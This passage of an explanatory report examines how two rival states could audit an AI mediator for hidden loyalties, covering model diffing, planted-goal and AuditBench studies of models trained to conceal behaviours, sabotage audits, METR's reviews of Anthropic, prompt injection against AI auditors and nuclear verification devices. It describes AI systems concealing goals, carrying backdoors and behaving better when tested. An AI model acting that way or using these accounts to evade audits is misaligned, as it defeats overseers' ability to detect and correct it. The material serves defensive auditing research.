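But the descriptions often get details wrong. One named a specific Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. They also warn that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger. The describing copy starts from the mediator's weights, so it could also be unable to describe the trigger.

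### Comparing the mediator with its starting model

An auditor usually has to search a whole model without knowing what its training was meant to do. A and B are better placed because they have the model from both before and after fine-tuning, and the specification states what the difference should be. Comparing the two versions is called model diffing, and Anthropic likens it to an editor using a change tracker to check only the new entries in an encyclopedia.

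Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much a simple comparison can reveal. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

1. They fed the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to each model and to the version from before its fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five word fragments, they subtracted the old activations from the new ones and averaged the differences.
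3. They translated the average difference into words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday questions, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had taught it.

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its difference from the original model translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", although the web passages had nothing to do with cats. An AI agent that received these results and could ask each model five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't receive the results did so for 39%.

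Nobody had tried to make these traits hard to find, except in six models that keep a word secret in a guessing game. The traces also seem to come from narrow training. Minder and colleagues found faint traces or none in models given the kind of broad training that produces a general chatbot.

The mediator's fine-tuning is narrow, so a comparison would probably work, but at first the states would learn little from it. The average difference reflects what the training examples have in common, so A and B would see words they expect, like "river" and "reservoir". If B had hidden 250 bad examples among 10,000, that 2.5% of the data might leave no visible trace in the average.

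The states can get a sharper comparison by training two extra copies, one without B's examples and one without A's. Subtracting the copy trained without B's examples from the full mediator would show mainly what B's examples added. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that the states could repeat this with several random seeds to see how much copies differ by chance. B's honest examples would also leave traces, such as the names of its canals, so people would still have to judge which traces look wrong.

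*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes another way to make the comparison, by looking for the autoencoder features that change most after a harmful fine-tuning. But no comparison with the starting model will reveal a slant that the starting model already had, because the slant is in both models and cancels out.

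### Searching for a planted goal

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit. They planted a hidden goal in a model and gave four teams different levels of access to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of the reward models that grade AI systems, such as giving higher grades to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover the overall goal of exploiting these biases, not just notice the odd recipes.

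Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had AI agents play it many times. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it stuck with an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents relied most on a search tool for the training data and tools for reading activations.

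A sparse autoencoder helped the agents only when its own training text included the invented documents, so it may have worked largely as an indirect way of searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the audit with tools trained only on general text. Agents that used the written descriptions could find the hidden goal without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help.

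This matters most for the starting model, whose data A and B may never see. They have less need of a tool that recovers fine-tuning examples, because they can read all of those themselves. The agents did better when they could search only the pretraining text than when they could search all of the data. When they had all of it, they looked mainly in the later stages of training, although the revealing documents were in the pretraining text. A and B might make the same mistake, because each expects the other to have tampered with the fine-tuning.

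### AuditBench

Testing with a single planted goal shows little about how often these tools work, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, in a weaker or a stronger form, so that these behaviours would also be hard to find.

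An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| The same, but the model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
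| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best questioning tools. On the easiest group of models, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, so their value seems to depend heavily on how the model was trained.

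Individual results varied a great deal. On one of the models that were sceptical about regulating AI, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a model trained to answer questions about activations. Other models gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, which is close to what A and B fear. None of the activation tools helped find this. But when the models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

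The hardest group had learned from sample conversations and then had the stronger training. The agent's average success rate on this group was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points. The river mediator would also learn from worked examples, so this group is probably the best guide to how well it would hide a loyalty. But the agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it started with no suspect. A government could use stronger investigators who know where to look.

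### Reading individual neurons

In late 2026, several groups argued that models are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Researchers had long believed that most neurons, the small computing units in a model's layers, respond to several unrelated things. The usual example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers built sparse autoencoders mainly to untangle these mixtures.

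*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

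*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computations can be described about as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the starting model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors.

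Some researchers doubt the larger claim. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton and Cammarata may both be right, since knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how a million of them together produce 52%. If 2% of a million neurons remain unexplained, a loyalty could still be hidden in those 20,000.

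Even so, neurons have a practical advantage for two rivals. If A and B each train a sparse autoencoder, they get two different dictionaries, and B has no reason to trust A's. The neurons are part of the mediator, so if A objects to neuron 2,760 in layer 28, B can look at the same neuron on its own computers.

Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A and B should expect any quick repair to a biased mediator to hide the bias in the same way. If they find a loyalty, it would be safer to remove the likely cause and retrain from the starting model.

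### False alarms and missed loyalties

A test of an auditing method should include models with no hidden loyalty, because a method that flagged every model would also catch all the disloyal ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor used only behavioural tests and identified all five correctly within two hours. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the automated part of the audit flagged only one of them. The auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

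The auditor found some warning signs in the two innocent models too, but put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%. A company can take its time investigating a warning sign, but in the river dispute, a state that wanted to delay the talks could publish it.

Such a state would soon find one. If A runs 20 independent checks on a perfectly fair mediator, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Some tools also produce false evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that adjusting a model's activations to make it more honest often led it to admit to faults it didn't have. In their audit, an agent succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right, so a successful agent may also have made nine false accusations.

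A clean result can be just as misleading. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that the mediator secretly favours B, and A's tools raise a false alarm on 10% of fair mediators. If the tools catch 80% of disloyal ones, a clean result lowers A's estimate to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

If they catch 22%, the rate for the hardest AuditBench models, the estimate falls only to about 18%, so A learns almost nothing from the audit. The theorem on undetectable backdoors also means that no tool is guaranteed to catch every backdoor.

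A and B can measure these rates for their own case. Each would plant loyalties in some copies of the mediator, leave others alone, and challenge the other side to tell them apart. But each side would probably keep secret its best method of hiding a loyalty, so the measured detection rates would be too high.

### Each state runs its own tools

Many of these tools come from American companies, so a state that distrusts American chips may distrust the tools too. The describing tool is the hardest to trust because it is also a language model, with billions of unreadable weights.

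Each state can solve this by running its own tools on the same weights, after checking the weights' fingerprint. B then doesn't have to trust A's tools or results. B can build its own tools using the training code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published, and its auditors could practise on the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues have released. Building a describing tool for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and the tool has to process about 500 word fragments for each list of activations it describes. B has the resources to do this, but A may still find things that B misses if A has better researchers.

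A trainer who knows which of these tools the states will use may be able to defeat it, and separate audits also help with this weakness. Replay leaves the mediator's trainer little opportunity, because any extra training would show, but the developer of the starting model or a state that contributes examples could still prepare for a known detector. As with its secret tests, each state should therefore publish a commitment to its tools and alarm threshold, and keep both secret until the weights are final.

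That still leaves the question of what to do when A reports an alarm and B reports none. The states could agree on a procedure in advance:

1. The state that objects reveals the tool, the text it used and the neurons or features that caused the alarm. The other state repeats the measurement, which should give identical numbers if the arithmetic is repeatable.
2. The objecting state then has 30 days to find cases in which the mediator's proposals favour the other side by more than the agreed limit. The pattern in the activations tells it where to look.
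3. If it finds them, the mediator fails.
4. If it doesn't, it may demand one retraining with a new seed and without any examples it considers suspicious. After that, the same kind of alarm no longer counts as grounds for delay.

The fourth step is a compromise. A real loyalty might show in the activations while its trigger remains unknown, so the states shouldn't ignore an alarm just because nobody can reproduce the behaviour. But without a limit on retraining, either state could use repeated alarms to postpone the mediation for years.

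## Third-party auditors

The states can run their own tests and tools only on files they hold. They have everything that went into the fine-tuning, but the company that developed the starting model may refuse to give either government access to its pretraining data, logs or staff. It might give that access to an outside auditor who promises to report only the findings. An auditor can also help parties that hold all the files but lack the experts to examine them, such as two farmers' associations that share a canal.

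### How much an auditor has to see

Until recently, most outside auditors could only query a model and see its outputs (black-box access). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that they also need access to the model's internals and to records of its development. Auditors who have the weights and activations can attack the model more effectively, look for the causes of what it does, and fine-tune a copy to bring out behaviour that other tests miss. The data, code and internal test results let them examine how the model was trained and choose better tests.

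*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing in part that a model's answers to an auditor match its behavior in practice. This assumption is less safe now that some models behave better when they know they are being tested.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, they get more non-public information and examine the whole company, not just one system. At the fourth, they can rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the third and fourth are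 not yet feasible.

A and B need something like the fourth level, because they suspect deception. They can come close to it for the fine-tuning, which they can replay themselves. For the starting model they will probably have to settle for the first or second level, and the auditor should ask for five things:

- **The data**, to search for planted documents and for text about the river.
- **The code**, to find any step that the developer's published description leaves out.
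- **The training record**, to replay a random sample of steps.
- **The weights**, to confirm that their fingerprint matches the model A and B received.
- **The staff**, to ask who could change the files and why a run stopped and restarted.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The second claim is close to what A and B want to know about their mediator.

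In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes but kept their conclusions.

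The auditors' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

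The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same overall conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much.

The reviewers couldn't confirm the underlying facts either, because they had only the company's own account. If Anthropic had left a failure out of the internal report, the reviewers would probably have missed it. Even an honest account can contain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report, from February, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report and would probably have disagreed without it.

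Anthropic has since offered more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication but can demand redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

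Giving an auditor more access doesn't necessarily give readers more evidence. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. As a result, METR knew much more than it had in its October review, but its readers had to take more on trust.

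### Writing for two hostile readers

Many readers will accept METR's word about evidence they can't see. A and B are less likely to, because each will assume that whatever the auditor withheld helps the other side. If the auditor writes that the developer's security was "weaker than its public documents suggest" and withholds the details, each will conclude that the other's spies got in.

The auditor can't prevent this suspicion, but can give it less to work on:

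1. Both states receive the same report at the same moment. Neither sees an early draft, and any factual correction that a state or the developer asks for is visible to both.
2. Each redaction comes with a note giving who asked for it, what kind of information it covers, and whether the conclusion would look stronger or weaker without it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a simpler version, a statement that nothing redacted was important to the conclusions except where the report says so.
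3. The auditor publishes a commitment to the full text and leaves a copy in a vault that needs a key from each state.
4. The report separates what the auditor measured from what the developer's staff said, and gives the kinds of favouritism that the audit could have missed.

The fourth rule matters most if the audit finds no problems. METR's October review was useful because it explained why METR thought the risk was low, and that reasoning will stop applying as models improve. A mediator might pass its audit because it has no backdoor or because no test contained the trigger, and the states need to know how well the auditor could distinguish the two cases.

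In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra warned that the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing" AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. The river audit has fewer of these problems, because A and B have written down what they want to establish and can check much of it by comparing fingerprints. But the warning does apply to checking whether the starting model has a hidden loyalty.

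### One auditor, two auditors or a joint team

The states could hire a single neutral auditor, appoint one each, or form a joint team that reports to both.

| | One neutral auditor | One auditor per side | A joint team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they must see** | Data, code, training record, weights and staff | The same five things for both auditors, with interviews held together | The same five things, with a member from each side present for each |
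| **Who pays** | Each state pays half in advance, whatever the result | Each state pays its own auditor | Each state pays half of a shared budget |
| **Who may be excluded** | Nationals of A, B or any state with a stake in the river, and anyone with money in the developer or trainer | Each state may reject up to three of the other's nominees | Either state may strike names from a common list |
| **If auditors disagree** | There is no second opinion, so a state that doubts the result can only reject it | They repeat the disputed measurement together, and a third auditor settles only that point | All sign the measurements, and members may add dissenting conclusions |

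A single auditor costs least and is the easiest for a company to accept, but A and B have to find someone they both trust. That is difficult even when nobody alleges bad faith. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, which can take back any power METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

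Payment is less of a worry with METR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A and B should add a rule that only the two states together can end the auditor's access.

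If each state appoints its own auditor, it needs to trust only that one. Two auditors are also more likely to find a hidden bias. If each has a 60% chance of finding it and they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But if each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one rises to 19%, so the states need the rule about repeating measurements. The developer may also refuse to open its records to two engineers who report to governments, or it could insist that they read the files on its premises and take nothing away.

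A joint team only has to visit once, and its members can question each other's reasoning on the spot. But they may settle on the same wrong idea early. The two halves can reduce this risk by working separately for the first few weeks and then pooling their notes. Anthropic's automated auditors also did better at finding a hidden goal when they pooled findings from separate investigations. A majority vote would let the tie-breaking member control the outcome, while a unanimity rule would let B's members block any finding against B.

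The best arrangement for the river dispute is probably one auditor per side, with both reading the same files in the same room and writing separate reports. A single neutral auditor makes more sense for a small commercial dispute, where two audits could cost more than the sum at stake.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also lists systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration and mediation. The Act's preamble limits the dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitrator's award clearly has such effects, but a mediator's proposal arguably doesn't unless the parties sign it.

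The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, keep logs, document the system and allow for human oversight. An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even then, a party won't have a right to an independent audit, because the Act lets providers of dispute-resolution systems assess their own compliance.

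From 1 January 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require each large developer of frontier models to hire a third party every year "to perform an independent audit of compliance" (DLA Piper, 2026) with the safety framework that the law makes the developer publish. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that a company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

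The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, which don't include a mediator giving A three extra points of river. A and B could still learn something about a starting model from them. Skadden notes that the framework has to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. If an auditor found that protection missing, both states would have a reason to choose another model.

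Neither law provides a procedure for disputes between states. If A, B and the trainer are all outside the European Union and use the mediator only at home, the AI Act doesn't apply to them. The Illinois law requires a company to hire an auditor, but gives a foreign government no right to choose that auditor or direct the work. So A and B have to specify in their own agreement what audit they want and what happens if anyone refuses it.

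### AI auditors that forget what they read

Human auditors remember what they read, so if B lets the mediator learn from its confidential settlements with farming districts, B won't want A's auditor to read them, even if the auditor promises to keep them secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show how many of the files mention acre-feet, but not whether a settlement rewards B for something the agreed principles treat as irrelevant. Deciding that takes judgement, which an AI auditor could supply. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive for a company to share directly.

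In the river dispute, it could work like this:

1. A and B agree on one question, such as "Does any of these files give B more water than the principles justify?", and on the only possible answers, yes and no.
2. In the guarded room, the states load an AI auditor whose fingerprint both have checked, and B supplies the files with a commitment to each.
3. The auditor reads everything. Its answer leaves the room at a fixed time, so that a delay can't carry a message.
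4. The states cut the power and destroy the storage that held the auditor's notes.

Reading doesn't change a model's weights, so wiping the working memory removes everything the auditor learned, including the reasons for its answer. If A disputes a "no", the states can rerun the session on the committed files, provided the arithmetic is repeatable.

Even one-word answers leak information if there are enough of them. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish among about a million (2²⁰) possibilities, which might be enough to work out the smallest amount of water a district accepted. The agreement should fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

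B could also hide an instruction in one of the settlements telling the auditor to answer "no", just as it might hide one in its submission to the mediator. The states should plant such instructions in practice files and see whether the auditor follows them.

### Who checks the AI auditor?

If an AI auditor vouches for the mediator's data, A has to ask who trained the auditor. A second AI could check the first, but then somebody has to check the second. The same problem applies to Anthropic's August risk report, which includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the company's own model. If Claude had a hidden loyalty, its approval would be weak evidence, but its criticisms could still be useful because people can check them.

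Human auditing has the same regress, because someone must audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose to end it with an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. This body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, but it would need a government to approve its standards, and A and B have no government above them.

Having to verify the auditor as well does little harm if the auditor's job is much narrower than the mediator's. A and B can test the auditor on 300 practice files that clearly break the principles and 300 that clearly follow them, whereas they have no answer key for the fair division of the river. If the auditor catches all 300 bad files, it probably misses fewer than 1% of files like those. The 300 good files show how often it raises a false alarm. If the auditor gives the number of any file it flags, someone both states accept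 can read that file, so they need hardly any trust in the auditor when it reports a violation.

A "no" from the auditor is harder to trust, because whoever trained it could have added a trigger that turns "yes" into "no". The theorem on undetectable backdoors applies to an auditor that answers yes or no, so 300 practice files would not reveal the trigger. But the trigger works only if someone also puts it into the audited files, so if B supplies those files, B must have no part in training the auditor.

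In the simplest arrangement, A trains the auditor that reads B's files, and B trains the one that reads A's. A can trust a "no" from a model it trained itself, so the regress stops there. But B then has to worry that A trained its auditor to answer a different question, such as whether any district settled for less than half of its claim. The guarded room limits what A can learn to one yes or no, and B can check for this trick by testing the auditor on invented files before handing over the real ones.

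None of this works for a question as broad as "Is this mediator fair?" To test an auditor on that, A and B would need a set of mediators that they already knew to be fair or unfair. They could plant loyalties in some mediators themselves, but finding those would be poor evidence that the auditor could find one that someone had carefully hidden. A and B would then be unable to verify either the auditor or the mediator.

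## Jointly designed measuring devices in nuclear disarmament

Nuclear powers have spent more than thirty years looking for a machine that two rivals can both rely on. When one state (the host) promises to dismantle a warhead, another state's inspectors want evidence that the object in the container is a warhead. They could measure its radiation, but detailed readings would reveal how the host builds its weapons. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

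The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing beyond the result, a check specialists call certification. The inspector has to be sure that the result comes from a real measurement and that the host can't change it with a hidden switch, which is called authentication. The two checks conflict. The inspector would like to take the device home after the measurement and open it, but by then its memory may hold warhead secrets. The host would like to build the device and keep it under guard, but that would give the host ample opportunity to tamper with it.

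In the early 2000s, American officials showed visiting Russian inspectors a green light as confirmation that some weapon components were real. One of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green light and a battery. Alex Glaser, a Princeton professor who works on disarmament, tells the story in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). He thinks the Russians had a point, because a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can turn the light green at will.

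### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, launched the Trilateral Initiative in Vienna on 17 September 1996 (Nicholas, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*, 2023). Its aim was for the agency to monitor material that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes. Converting all of it into unclassified forms might have taken decades, so the agency needed a way to check plutonium while its shape and composition were still classified.

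The three parties' experts went through every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on three yes-or-no questions, which Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, set out:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 at most 0.1? Plutonium for weapons contains little plutonium-240, while plutonium from power reactors contains more.
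- Is the mass above a minimum agreed for that facility?

The device would answer the first two questions from the energies of the gamma rays, which differ from one isotope to another. For the mass, it would also count neutrons that arrive close together, because a splitting nucleus releases several at once. It would then compare the hidden results with the agreed limits and display only pass or fail. If the minimum were 2 kilograms, the inspector couldn't tell a container with 2.1 kilograms from one with 4.

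A pass did not prove that the plutonium came from a warhead, although that was the most important thing to verify for disarmament. The experts had considered checking this too, but thought it would put too many secrets at risk.

Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA office in charge of the project, describes the safeguards in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*. An enclosure would keep secret data in and stop outside signals from interfering with the measurement. A watchdog circuit would disable the device if anyone opened it. The IAEA would also have plutonium samples that should pass every test and others that should fail, so inspectors could see both results on the display.

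Those samples would expose a device that was only a light and a battery, but not one that measured the samples correctly and then passed a particular container regardless of its contents. A and B's tests could miss a backdoor in the mediator in the same way.

### Who builds the device

The three parties considered two ways of supplying the equipment. The IAEA could build it and let the states review it, but a review might take as long as 18 months. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the agency would take away a sample to examine while the rest stayed under seal. Cliff and colleagues report that the experts thought the second option was more workable.

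It also fitted the states' demands better. According to Shea, every instrument had to come from the country that would use it, and that country would certify that it couldn't be used for spying. The IAEA couldn't follow its normal authentication procedures under these requirements. Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

Yet the Joint Working Group of experts from the three parties concluded that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the mission. They had shown that an information barrier could protect the secrets and had built a prototype. But they had not settled how an inspector could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, an account of a later talk by Shea at a disarmament centre in Vienna, lists this among the unresolved issues. The experts also had not agreed on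 what would happen if a container failed, including the status of the other containers.

The project ended for political reasons before anyone had to answer these questions. The United States wanted Russia to submit about as much plutonium as it did, in about the same forms. But the Americans planned to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and didn't get it. By Shea's later account, the new administrations in both countries decided in 2002 to "call it a success, and walk away". They had other priorities, and a separate deal in 2000 on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away from the project.

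The Trilateral Initiative is evidence that two rivals can agree on what a shared device should measure and how it should work, but it did not show that either would accept the device's results for the other's plutonium.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway get them. So when the two countries began working together on verification in 2007, they had a legal reason as well as a military one to keep warhead designs from the inspectors. They agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each built a prototype from it.

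The device had a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered control unit made from ordinary commercial parts. It showed a green or red light and then deleted all other data. Before the device was used, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could examine the one removed. After a measurement, they could open every module except the one that processed the data. The first version tested only for cobalt-60 inside a mock bomb, as a substitute for plutonium that reveals no weapon secrets.

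A later version of the device measured plutonium and checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, describes the tests. In autumn 2012, they took the device to a nuclear site at Dounreay in Scotland and measured samples of hundreds of grams with a range of ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, watched. They then improved the analysis and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised reference samples. The results let them estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory.

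They also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it for the chip. An inspector who approves the Ada text still has to trust the compiler, because a corrupted one could add its own instructions. Assembly code is tedious to read but very close to what the chip runs.

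### Confidence outside the laboratory

At Dounreay and in the 2014 tests, people could compare the device's result with what they knew about the sample. In a real inspection, only the host would know what was in the container. Norway and the United Kingdom were still working out how to interpret a pass or a fail in that situation. They called their device a research tool and said several factors would make it hard to use in the field.

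In 2010, Britain hosted a practice inspection at one of its weapons sites. Security rules kept the Norwegian inspectors from learning how the containers were made, and they also knew too little about the building where they would use the detector. They couldn't rule out that the host might cause a false reading, for example by placing something else nearby, so they never worked out a suitable plan for the measurement. Even a detector that nobody had tampered with would not have solved this, because the host could have changed its surroundings.

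The host had reasons for caution too. In an earlier exercise, with the roles reversed, the British inspectors asked to measure the mock bomb outside its container. The Norwegian hosts refused, suspecting a trick. According to Cliff and colleagues, the inspectors admitted they had asked partly to get more time to look at the bomb's shape.

Inspectors also faced what Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, calls the "initialisation problem". Carefully tracking a sealed container from room to room is of little use if they can't confirm that it held the declared warhead at the start.

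Britain and Norway are allies, and nobody tried to cheat in their early exercises. Their joint design gives A and B a useful model of procedure, but it doesn't show that two hostile states would trust the result.

### Taking nine copies apart

Suppose a host and an inspector need one detector. They build ten copies of an agreed design, store them under both sides' seals, and draw one at random for use. They then take the other nine apart together and compare every component with the design.

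If the host has altered one of the ten copies, the host succeeds only when the draw picks that copy, which happens one time in ten. Otherwise, the inspector finds it while examining the other nine. If the host alters two copies, the inspector will always find at least one. The inspector never has to open the detector that measured the warhead, so the host's secrets stay safe. The method also protects the host against an inspector who has hidden a transmitter in one copy.

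Opening fewer copies is cheaper but makes cheating less risky. If the inspector opens only four of the nine, a host that altered one copy still succeeds 10% of the time, but the inspector catches the alteration only 40% of the time. In the other 50% of cases, the altered copy stays unopened in storage and nobody learns of the attempt.

An altered copy could also escape inspection and be put to use. Under the Trilateral Initiative's preferred scheme, the agency would have taken away a sample to inspect and kept the rest for use. If the states had built ten detectors and the agency had taken three, a single altered one would have had a 70% chance of being among the seven that remained.

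The one-in-ten odds depend on two conditions. First, neither side may learn the result of the draw until all the copies are sealed, so the parties need a joint draw like the one A and B use for their random seed. Second, the people examining the copies must be able to recognise an alteration. If the host alters all ten copies in a way that nobody can detect, the examiners will find nine identical devices and wrongly trust the tenth.

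### Processors from the 1970s

Such an alteration is plausible because modern chips contain billions of transistors. Many earlier information barriers were complicated even without the newest chips. An American system built to support the Trilateral Initiative used five computers, and one of its successors ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a device that a host would allow near a warhead and an inspector would also trust.

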